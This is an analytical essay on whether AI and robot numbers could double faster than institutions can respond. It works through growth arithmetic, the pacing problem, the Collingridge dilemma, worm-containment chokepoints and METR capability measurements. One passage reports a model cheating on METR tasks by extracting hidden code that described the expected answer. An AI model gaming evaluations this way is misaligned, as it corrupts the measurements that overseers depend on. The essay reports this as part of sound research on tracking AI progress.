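# Can AI and robot production grow faster than human institutions can respond?

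## The dispute and the terms it needs

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that governments, regulators and armed forces may soon be unable to plan for the world in which their plans take effect. Owners can copy AI software as often as their hardware allows, and robots may one day do most of the work of building more robots. AI systems or robots could then multiply so fast that a law, regulation or military plan would be out of date before anyone had carried it out. Other writers doubt this. They reply that factories and power stations take years to build, and that firms adopt new machines slowly. They also argue that governments have moved very fast in emergencies, and that officials can use AI too.

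On 1 July the United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of its scientific panel on AI, whose members warn that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In June, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had written of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus" and feared that the first policy measures were at least a year behind the technology. By September two journalists, Satariano and Kang, were writing in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* that the gap was growing. These are judgements rather than measurements, and Amodei's company helps to set the pace of AI development.

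### The argument in three premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI systems or robots could multiply with short doubling times (the doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double).
2. Institutions respond slowly.
3. Nobody can speed the response up, or prepare it well enough in advance, to close the gap.

Therefore plans made in the ordinary way will be obsolete before they take effect.

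"Short" and "slowly" are meaningful here only relative to each other. A doubling time of two years is short compared with a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate, but long compared with a traffic order that takes a week. The argument also shifts from "could" in premise 1 to "will" in the conclusion. The premises support only the claim that ordinary plans could be obsolete in time. The stronger conclusion requires evidence that the fast growth will happen.

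*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest version of the argument. In support of premise 1, it estimates that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year. This population is the number of copies of AI models that the available hardware could run, whether or not they are at work in the economy. The estimate multiplies the yearly growth in computing power for running AI models, about 2.5-fold, by the yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability, about tenfold.

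For premise 2, the paper offers a thought experiment in which the events of the century after 1925 happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. People would not speed up, so the paper adds a second picture, in which technology changes at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Both pictures illustrate what a tenfold acceleration would mean for decision-makers, but the evidence that one is coming has to come from the growth figures. On premise 3, the paper allows that AI advisers might help significantly, but it holds that human brains and institutional calendars would still limit good decisions, and that learning by trial and error over a lifetime would be too slow.

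The conclusion needs all three premises, so a critic has to defeat only one.

Doubts about production and adoption count against premise 1. Robots need motors, metals and factories, and how fast they could multiply is disputed. Software escapes some of those limits, but its progress may not last. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically. That range supports the claim that production could outpace institutions, but falls well short of showing that it will.

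Governments' record in emergencies counts against premise 2, as do cases in which regulators started late and caught up. Critics of premise 3 point to AI tools for officials and to triggers, which are measurable conditions, agreed in advance, for starting a response that is already authorised. A further objection is that the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, because some rules work regardless of how many machines there are. For example, if every robot needs a part that only two firms make, an order to those firms works as well for a million robots as for a thousand.

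### Doubling times and the stages of a response

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Suppose a town has 100 delivery robots and the number doubles every six months. The town has 200 after six months, 400 after a year, 800 after eighteen months and 1,600 after two years. The last six months add 800 robots, more than the 700 added in the previous eighteen. A quantity that starts at N and has a doubling time d reaches N × 2^(t/d) after time t. At 25-fold growth a year, the figure for the AI population, the doubling time is about two and a half months. Human research effort grows at about 4% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and so takes nearly 18 years to double.

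Response time is the time from a change in the world to the moment an institution's answer takes effect. In that time, people notice the change, decide what to do about it, authorise the action and carry it out. If the town's council wanted to limit robots on the pavements, it might take three months for complaints to come in and someone to count the machines. The council might then spend six months arguing over what it wants, nine months getting a vote, a budget and permission from the national government, and six months hiring inspectors and issuing permits. Over those two years, the number of robots would grow from 100 to 1,600.

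Speeding up only one stage has a limited effect. Even if the council got its authority overnight, the other stages would still take fifteen months, and the inspectors would find about 570 robots when they arrived.

The same four stages apply to a military staff, whose plans are often longer and harder to change halfway. A campaign plan covers a series of linked operations towards a strategic goal over months or years. A staff might plan to destroy an enemy's air defences in the spring, take two ports in the summer and move inland the following year. The plan for the last phase depends on a guess, made before the first phase began, about how many drones the enemy will have by then. American staffs also keep plans for wars that may never happen. An OPLAN is a full operation plan, and a CONPLAN is a shorter version that they would complete in a crisis.

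DefenseScoop's *The future of war arrived. We aren't ready*, an opinion piece from the spring of 2026, argues that all of these are already obsolete. Its author, whom National Security Journal identifies as the retired rear admiral Lorin Selby, ran the US Navy's research office. Selby's reasons come mainly from Ukraine, where the time between finding a target and striking it has shrunk from days to minutes and cheap drones have destroyed million-dollar platforms. His evidence is weaker than his claim. He later changes "every" plan to "most" plans, the plans are secret, so readers cannot check them, and he discloses that he now works with companies that build autonomous systems. His complaint is also more about new kinds of weapon than about numbers, and new kinds of weapon can make a plan obsolete without exponential growth.

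### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it, is older than the present dispute. The name goes back to the "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University, which led to the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his chapter, Marchant collects cases of steady exponential growth, including computing power and DNA sequencing, and argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have meanwhile become slower than they were some decades ago.

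One of Marchant's examples is about ozone. The US Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard and did not allow for changes to it, although the same statute obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to revise the standard periodically. Any revision would make the old requirements absurd. The drafters could have avoided this with one more clause and no faster procedure, so the example may illustrate a problem other than slowness. Marchant proposes similar legal fixes, including quicker rule-making, specialised courts, compulsory periodic reviews and sunset clauses, under which a law lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. So the book that made the pacing problem well known does not support premise 3 in its strong form, because its editors thought that the gap was growing but that lawyers could do a good deal about it.

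The Collingridge dilemma is a separate problem, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the book's best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge added that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Nobody knows enough about the harm early on to justify control, and once the harm is clear, firms, workers and customers rely on the technology and will resist.

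*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, shows that people quote the dilemma more often than they read the book. Collingridge wanted decisions about technology to be corrigible, meaning that people can discover their mistakes and correct them at a bearable cost. He did not conclude that control was hopeless. His advice included keeping several technical options open, preferring systems that still perform well when some things go wrong, and avoiding reliance on a few very large installations.

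The dilemma and the pacing problem are better kept apart, although some sources combine them. Technology Liberation Front treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem, and *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) cites Collingridge and Marchant together for a single "classical pacing problem". A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but in the early years of a technology it still would not know which law to pass. Regulators may also know exactly what a harm is and still lag behind it. Doubling time connects the two ideas, because the faster a technology grows, the less time there is between the first good evidence of harm and the point at which too many people depend on the technology for it to be changed.

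Recent reports on AI describe an "evidence dilemma". For Bengio and colleagues, the choice is between acting too early, which can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data, which can leave society exposed. In the UN panel's version, as summarized in UN India's *AI explained*, the risk of waiting is that the technology may have moved on by the time enough evidence exists. Unlike Collingridge's late regulator, who at least understands the problem, the UN panel's may understand only an outdated version of it.

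*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, accepts that the tension between knowledge and control is real but argues that it is less disabling than its strongest statements suggest. Industrial democracies have cut many kinds of pollution, and civil aviation has grown steadily safer. Regulators usually started late but caught up. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone reduced their emissions. In many of these cases, the harm came from flows of energy and material that scientists already understood, even when the machine was new. In others, such as nuclear power and aviation, a small number of competent operators could build precaution into their equipment and routines.

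This is the best evidence against premise 2, but the article itself states its limits. Catching up counts as success only where there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage. The article also lists kinds of risk that societies have managed badly, including risks from diffuse, weakly defined capabilities and risks that depend on how people react to an innovation. General-purpose AI looks more like these than like car exhaust. Robots are a mixed case, because officials already know how to count factories, electricity use and shipments of metal. The car example also involved slower growth, since the number of cars never doubled every few months.

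### Forecast, planning assumption and recommendation

Writers on outpacing often treat three different claims as one. The first is a forecast that outpacing will happen, or will happen with some probability. The second is a planning assumption that one should plan as if it might happen. The third is a recommendation that one should therefore act now, in some particular way.

Events can show a forecast to be wrong. A planning assumption can be sound even if the event it describes never happens, because people adopt it to avoid the harm of being unprepared. An engineer who designs a bridge for a once-in-a-century flood is not predicting that flood for next year. A recommendation also needs some reason to think that the proposed action would work and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

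Bengio and colleagues offer an assessment without specific policy recommendations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that advanced AI will probably compress a century of technological development into less than a decade, and that people should therefore prepare now, for instance by spreading data centres across democratic countries and removing rules that keep officials from using AI. Amodei wants governments to regulate the most advanced models much like aircraft, with compulsory tests and independent audits before release, according to Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*. A reader can accept a forecast of rapid change without supporting these measures, or support some of them while thinking the forecast improbable.

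Suppose, using invented figures, that preparing costs 5 and being caught unprepared costs 100. If preparation would avert the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of outpacing is above 5%, so even a confident sceptic might choose to prepare. If it would avert only half the loss, the chance must be above 10%. If it would avert nothing, which is premise 3 in its strongest form, preparing is never worthwhile, even if outpacing is certain. People who call for action now therefore need premise 3 to be partly false, so that the gap is too wide for institutions as they are but work done beforehand can still narrow it.

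## What it means for growth to outpace a response

The town had 100 delivery robots when the council's two years began and 1,600 when the inspectors started work. Whether the robots outpaced the council depends on how many the inspectors could handle. The rules would have worked as intended if the council had hired enough inspectors for 2,000 robots, but they would have failed on the first day if it had hired enough for only 400.

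Growth therefore outpaces a response when, by the time the response takes effect, the growth exceeds what the planners prepared for. Let N be the quantity at the start, d its doubling time, R the response time, and K the largest quantity that the response can handle on the day it takes effect. While the institution gets ready, the quantity multiplies by 2^(R/d). Outpacing means that

N × 2^(R/d) > K.

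The exponent R/d is the number of doublings that fit into the response time, so R and d must be in the same unit. The table assumes a response time of 24 months and a starting stock of 100 robots. These figures, like all the robot and council figures that follow, are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Doubling time (months) | Doublings in 24 months | Growth factor | 100 robots become | Months until the number triples |
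|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1/3 | about 1.3 | 126 | 114 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 200 | 38 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 400 | 19 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 1,600 | 9.5 |

Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over a given period, which is why the last row is so far from the others. It also means the stock grows more during any delay. If the council needs an extra year, a stock that doubles every 72 months grows by another 12%, while one that doubles every six months quadruples.

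### Planning margin and wrong forecasts

A plan can usually absorb some error. Its planning margin is how many times larger than expected a quantity can become before the plan fails. Suppose the planners expect the number of robots to stay at 100 but hire inspectors for 300, to be safe. Their margin is 3. A plan with margin m, made by people who expect no growth, stays valid for

d × log₂(m),

where log₂(m) is the number of doublings it takes to multiply by m. Tripling takes about 1.58 doublings, so with a doubling time of 12 months the plan lasts about 19 months. The inspectors need 24 months to arrive, and they come five months too late.

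Extra margin gains little time. Raising it from 3 to 6 gains twelve months but requires hiring for another 300 robots. Gaining twelve more months requires hiring for another 600. Hospitals had the same problem in 2020. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before governments imposed restrictions. At that rate, doubling a country's hospital capacity would have gained it only three days.

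Most planners expect some growth, and the growth they expect need not hurt them. Growth causes trouble mainly when they underestimate it. Suppose a council starts with 100 robots, and the number doubles every 12 months. If the council foresees this, it can hire enough inspectors for the 400 robots it will have after two years. If it expects a doubling time of 24 months instead, it will have prepared for only 200, half the actual number. After four years there will be four times as many robots as it planned for, because the error also grows exponentially. Preparing for three times the expected number would cover the error for only about 38 months. Foreseen growth can still overwhelm a council that can't afford inspectors for 400 robots, but that council knows about the problem from the start and can look for a different solution.

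In early 2020, British planners underestimated how fast COVID-19 was spreading. The consensus among the government's scientific advisers was that cases were doubling every five to six days or so, when they were actually doubling about every three. Pellis and colleagues found that new restrictions typically took at least nine days to show in the case counts, because infected people needed time to fall ill, reach hospital and get a test result. In nine days, cases would have multiplied by about 3 at the rate the advisers expected, but they multiplied by 8 at the real rate. After the government asked people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March, daily confirmed cases kept rising for nine days, roughly eightfold. The whole response took longer than this nine-day lag, because the government also needed time to decide on and authorise the measures.

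### Responses that grow or adjust

The inspectors' capacity can multiply too. If it doubles every c months while the robots double every d months, and c is longer than d, the number of robots per unit of capacity has a doubling time of

d × c / (c − d).

If the number of robots doubles every 12 months and inspection capacity doubles every 18, the ratio of robots to capacity doubles every 36 months. A threefold margin then lasts 57 months, instead of the 19 it would last if capacity stayed fixed. If capacity also doubles every 12 months, the ratio stays constant, and if capacity doubles faster than that, the ratio falls. Doubling the staff once, with no further growth, delays the shortfall by only 12 months, whereas continued compounding also pushes back every later deadline. Compounding is hard for a public body to sustain, though, because each new class of inspectors needs teachers, offices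 and another vote on the budget.

An institution might also manage without a good forecast by adjusting its response as conditions change, much as a thermostat heats a house without knowing tomorrow's weather. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models a government that tightens or relaxes restrictions according to the latest case counts. The simulated outbreak starts with 100 exposed people, and the counts come from either hospital tests, which are 14 days old, or rapid public testing, which are two days old. The fresher counts cut cumulative cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%. Although this result comes from a model, it suggests that a response can succeed despite a bad forecast. It also shows how much depends on the observational lag, the part of the response time that passes before anyone reliably notices a change.

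Delay also limits feedback, and for simple systems engineers can calculate by how much. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses the example of a person balancing a stick on one hand. A stick that starts to tip moves away from upright at an exponential rate p, and the person reacts after a delay τ of about 0.3 seconds. Any method of balancing magnifies errors in what the person sees by a factor of at least e^(τp) in the worst case. A quantity with doubling time d grows at the rate p = ln 2/d, so with a delay of R the factor is e^(R × ln 2/d), which is 2^(R/d) again.

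The factor is about 2.6 for a stick with an effective length of one metre and about 6.7 for one of 25 centimetres, if the person watches a point high enough on the stick. Short sticks are harder to balance, as anyone can check with an extendable pointer. The theorem covers linear systems close to a balance point, so it applies to a town council only by analogy. If robots doubled every six years, a council trying to hold their numbers steady with a two-year delay could rely on its own counts. If they doubled every six months, a small counting error could grow to sixteen times its size. Feedback can replace a forecast only when the response time is short compared with the doubling time.

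### Small stocks, ceilings and growth that nobody counts

Institutions may keep up with very fast growth if the starting stock is small, so predicting whether they will requires a decent count of that stock as well as the growth rate. Suppose a country has ten robots of a new kind, their number doubles every three months, and its inspectors will be able to handle 10,000 in two years. By then there will be 2,560 robots, which is within the inspectors' capacity. But if the first count missed most of the robots and there were really 100, the total will pass 10,000 after about 20 months instead of 30, before the inspectors are ready.

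Exponential growth also stops somewhere. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which at first doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Doubling at that rate for the full ten minutes, about 70 times, would have turned one copy into a 22-digit number of copies. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports about 75,000 infected machines in the first half hour, which they think is an undercount. Sixteen doublings, or a little over two minutes, would have nearly reached that number. The worm then began to run out of network capacity and machines to infect.

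So the formula holds only while growth stays well below its ceiling. If a town has room for 500 robots and enough inspectors to check 600, the robots can't outpace the inspectors, however quickly they double. The ceiling didn't help the people responding to the worm. Many sites began to block its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could.

Slow growth can also outpace a response if nobody measures it. Suppose an office can handle 300 robots, and there are now 100, with the number doubling every six years. The number passes 300 after nine and a half years, but nobody counts until year fifteen, so the office is over capacity for more than five years before anyone knows. By then there are about 570 robots. Enlarging the office takes another two years, by which time there are over 700. Almost all of the response time is observational lag. Measuring the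 wrong thing can do similar damage. In the stick-balancing model, looking at a low point on the stick makes the task harder than shortening the stick does. A council that counts only registered robots while unregistered ones multiply may have much the same problem.

### Chokepoints and responses authorised in advance

Inspecting robots takes more work as their number grows. Some responses avoid this by acting at a chokepoint, a single place where one action affects every unit, such as a chip supplier or a model's provider. For such a response, K has no fixed limit. In international relations, the idea is best known from Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), which argued that economic networks concentrate power in key nodes, and that some states can use these nodes to gather information or deny adversaries access. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner,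 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. Whoever controls a chokepoint may therefore use it for purposes that have little to do with safety.

A simulation of a computer worm suggests how much time a chokepoint can save. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues modelled the worm on Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours in July 2001. They tested two ways to keep infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines over a day. Blocking the address of each infected machine required a new list entry for every infection, and it worked only if defenders detected each infection and acted on it within 20 minutes. Blocking any message that contained the worm's code required only one update for all copies, and it allowed defenders up to two hours.

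The filter stopped the worm from spreading but did not clean the machines it had already reached, so the responders still had a deadline. An order that stops a factory from shipping robot motors has the same weakness, because it leaves existing robots on the streets. With a doubling time of d, their number will have multiplied by 2^(R/d) during the response time R. A provider that can shut down an AI model on its own servers is better placed, since this stops existing copies as well as new ones.

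A chokepoint also has to cover nearly everything. In the simulations, the ten largest internet providers could intercept almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines. If the 40 largest installed filters and reacted within two hours, the worm reached fewer than 5% of the machines. But when the worm was ten times as fast, even filters at the 100 largest providers, which covered about 99% of the paths, could not contain it. It infected at least 18% of the machines no matter how quickly the providers reacted, because it kept spreading along the paths they did not control. Similarly, if an order stops 99 out of every 100 robots and the rest go on doubling every six months, there will be as many robots as before in about 40 months.

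In 2017 Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found a chokepoint for WannaCry, a worm that disrupted hospitals. It may have affected up to 70,000 devices there, including medical equipment, according to the Open University's *What was the attack?*. Before running, each copy of the worm tried to reach a certain web address and shut itself down if it succeeded. Hutchins registered that address, which held back every copy that could reach it, and the registration would have cost the same however many copies there were. But a chokepoint like this works only until someone changes the design detail it depends on, and the SANS Internet Storm Center soon passed on reports of new versions with slightly different kill switches.

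Chokepoints in the supply of AI hardware are harder to design around. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that bottlenecks and chokepoints arise where a few actors control a flow of AI assets. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, looks for them at narrow physical steps where buyers have no substitute, such as a single design of extreme-ultraviolet scanner, the machine that prints the finest patterns on chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) finds that a chokepoint's power depends on how costly it is to switch suppliers, how long a new supplier takes to qualify, how much stock buyers hold, and how long new capacity takes to build. A large market share alone does not give a supplier this power. Two of these factors fit directly into the formula. If robot makers hold six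 months of chips, an institution's order to the chip supplier takes effect six months later, which lengthens R. The time needed to build a rival factory limits how long the order stays effective.

Hutchins was also quick because he did not have to ask anyone. In *how to accidentally stop a global cyber attacks*, Hutchins (2017) writes that his job included looking for unregistered addresses that malware used, and that he had registered several thousand of them in the past year. In effect, his employer had authorised the response in advance, although he did not know at the time what registering this address would do.

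For the town council, authorising a response in advance would remove the six months of arguing and the nine months of getting permission, leaving three months of noticing and six of hiring. The robots would grow from 100 to about 280 in those nine months, instead of to 1,600 over the full 24. The council would need to agree on a trigger for starting the response, and it would risk preparing for the wrong case. *Inside the Slammer Worm* gives an example of that risk. The worm was easy to block because it attacked a port, a numbered channel for internet traffic, that little important traffic used. If it had attacked the port that carries web pages, the same kind of filter might have done more harm than the worm.

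### The compressed century

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, contains the best-known example of growth outpacing a response. Its thought experiment fits the century after 1925 into a decade and sets out the calendar in detail.

If the century after 1925 had been compressed into ten years, an aircraft would have made the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926. The Manhattan Project would have started that October, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. Governments would have founded the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months. As the colonial empires dissolved, thirty new states would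 have gained independence and written constitutions within a year. People would have walked on the moon in mid-1929.

On this calendar, the 31-hour Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to persuade his submarine's captain, who wrongly believes war has begun, not to launch a nuclear torpedo. Nuclear close calls come more than once a year on average. The paper quotes Robert F. Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations. He believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

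If literally every process sped up tenfold, though, the same events would happen in the same order, only faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves point out. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes instead of 200 to answer Khrushchev, but he and his advisers would think, talk and read ten times as fast, so they could deliberate just as much.

Suppose a technology doubles every 120 months and a response to it takes 24 months. The technology grows by about 15% before the response takes effect. If both times are ten times shorter, the ratio of response time to doubling time (R/d) is unchanged, so the growth is still about 15%. If only the doubling time falls, to 12 months, the technology grows fourfold before the response takes effect. If the institution also halves its response time, the technology still doubles. The growth changes only when the technology and the response speed up by different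 amounts, which is why the paper adds its second picture, in which people are awake for only about a tenth of their normal waking day.

Some delays are hard to shorten because they are written into rules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this rule may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If technology advanced ten times as fast and the rule stayed the same, those 15 days would bring as much technological change as five months do now.

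The 31-hour version of the Cuban missile crisis is a less reliable guide. The real crisis took thirteen days partly because ships had to cross an ocean and people in Washington and Moscow had to write, read and argue. Faster research would not necessarily have shortened any of that. New weapons can leave less time to decide, as missiles did compared with bombers. But if technology alone sped up tenfold, the result might just as well be ten crises in the time of one, each about as long as before, with the same few officials handling several at once.

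MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an accelerated decade would bring distinctive problems because human decisions would struggle to keep up, though they do not claim it would be worse than a century at the ordinary pace. They expect technology to speed up unevenly. Fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would gain most, while drug development and particle physics would still have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. A medicines agency might therefore keep up while a software regulator fell behind.

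## How fast AI systems improve, multiply and spread

For software, premise 1 covers three quantities that can grow at very different speeds: how capable the best models are, how many copies of them the world's hardware could run, and how much people use them. Officials who write safety tests for new models have to keep up with capability. A bank regulator who wants to trace every AI agent that opens an account has to keep up with the number of copies, and a labour ministry has to keep up with use.

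### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known measurements of AI ability come from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks and times them, then runs an AI model on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty in hours of human work, and the AI itself usually finishes much sooner. As an example of what "half the time" means, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

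*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

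The 12-hour figure is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so few were left to show the upper limit of its ability. Growth from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months means a doubling every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the true figure was 5 hours, and 3.5 months if it was 66 hours.

Later models were harder to measure. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon METR measured depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

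METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report by The Information, a technology news site, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. The models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

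Suppose a government needs two years to set up a licensing scheme for AI models. If horizons doubled every seven months, they would be 11 times as long when the scheme opened as when work on it began. If they doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about 100 times as long.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks almost nothing of substance can be learned from the measurements, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its testers probably take longer than employees would, because they have less context. These objections cast more doubt on the horizon lengths than on the doubling times. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the gap between tidy tasks and real work were widening.

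Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of ability into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Short stays show that the leading companies are close together, but not necessarily that they are moving fast. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Under a rule of thumb reported in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success, so the lead was equivalent to less than half a doubling. Still, an agency that takes three months to test the best model will usually publish its results after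 another model has taken the lead.

### Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

So far the doubling times have been fixed, but they would shrink if AI systems did a growing share of the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this a software feedback loop. The loop may not last, because each improvement may be harder to find than the previous one. Suppose AI systems take 12 months to double their research output. If the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research, they will finish it in nine months, and the one after that in less than seven. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the last, the next two will take 18 and 27 months, and progress will slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of sustained acceleration at roughly even.

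The most direct evidence for a loop in which AI speeds up its own development comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks. METR published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

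Outsiders can't check much of this. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and that METR admits readers must trust its judgement more than they should have to. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The case for acceleration relies on three models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. This adds months to the observational lag for a regulator who sees only released models.

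Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that no such loop is visible in real work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he interpreted OpenAI's records of its own research tasks as showing roughly flat performance. His November essay adds newer data from OpenAI and a similar chart from Google. At 80% reliability, the models handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart and the Epoch index are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

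A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, the real-work horizon would reach the benchmark's present level in under two years. Naam's case therefore depends on his other finding, that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That finding uses a few months of data from one company, and researchers may give the models harder jobs as they improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

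Naam and METR could both be largely right. METR heard that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and a model that often fails at a half-hour job on its own may still save time for someone who checks its work. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. There is fairly good evidence of faster progress on checkable tasks at one company, but much less evidence for a loop that could run without people.

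### How many copies the hardware could run

Even if models stopped improving, their owners could run more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate 25-fold yearly growth in the AI population by combining very roughly 2.5-fold growth in compute with a tenfold gain in efficiency. They base the efficiency figure on prices. Processing a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, cost $20 with GPT-3.5 when it came out in late 2022. By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years, or around tenfold a year.

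The compute figure is still accurate. According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity, measured by the chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Total installed capacity has grown somewhat faster, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. Newer chips are also better suited to running models, so capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

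The tenfold annual efficiency gain is harder to judge. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, so tenfold looks cautious. OpenAI's own results from November also suggest a faster fall. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra, released about eleven weeks earlier, on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A tenfold annual fall would have cut the cost by less than half in that time.

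But prices are an imperfect guide to how many copies will fit on a chip. They fall partly because newer chips do more work per dollar. The compute figure already includes those chips, so multiplying it by the fall in prices counts some of the same progress twice. Prices may also fall because sellers accept lower profits. And the price falls are for a fixed level of ability. Copies as good as GPT-3.5 became 500 times cheaper, but by then most users wanted something better.

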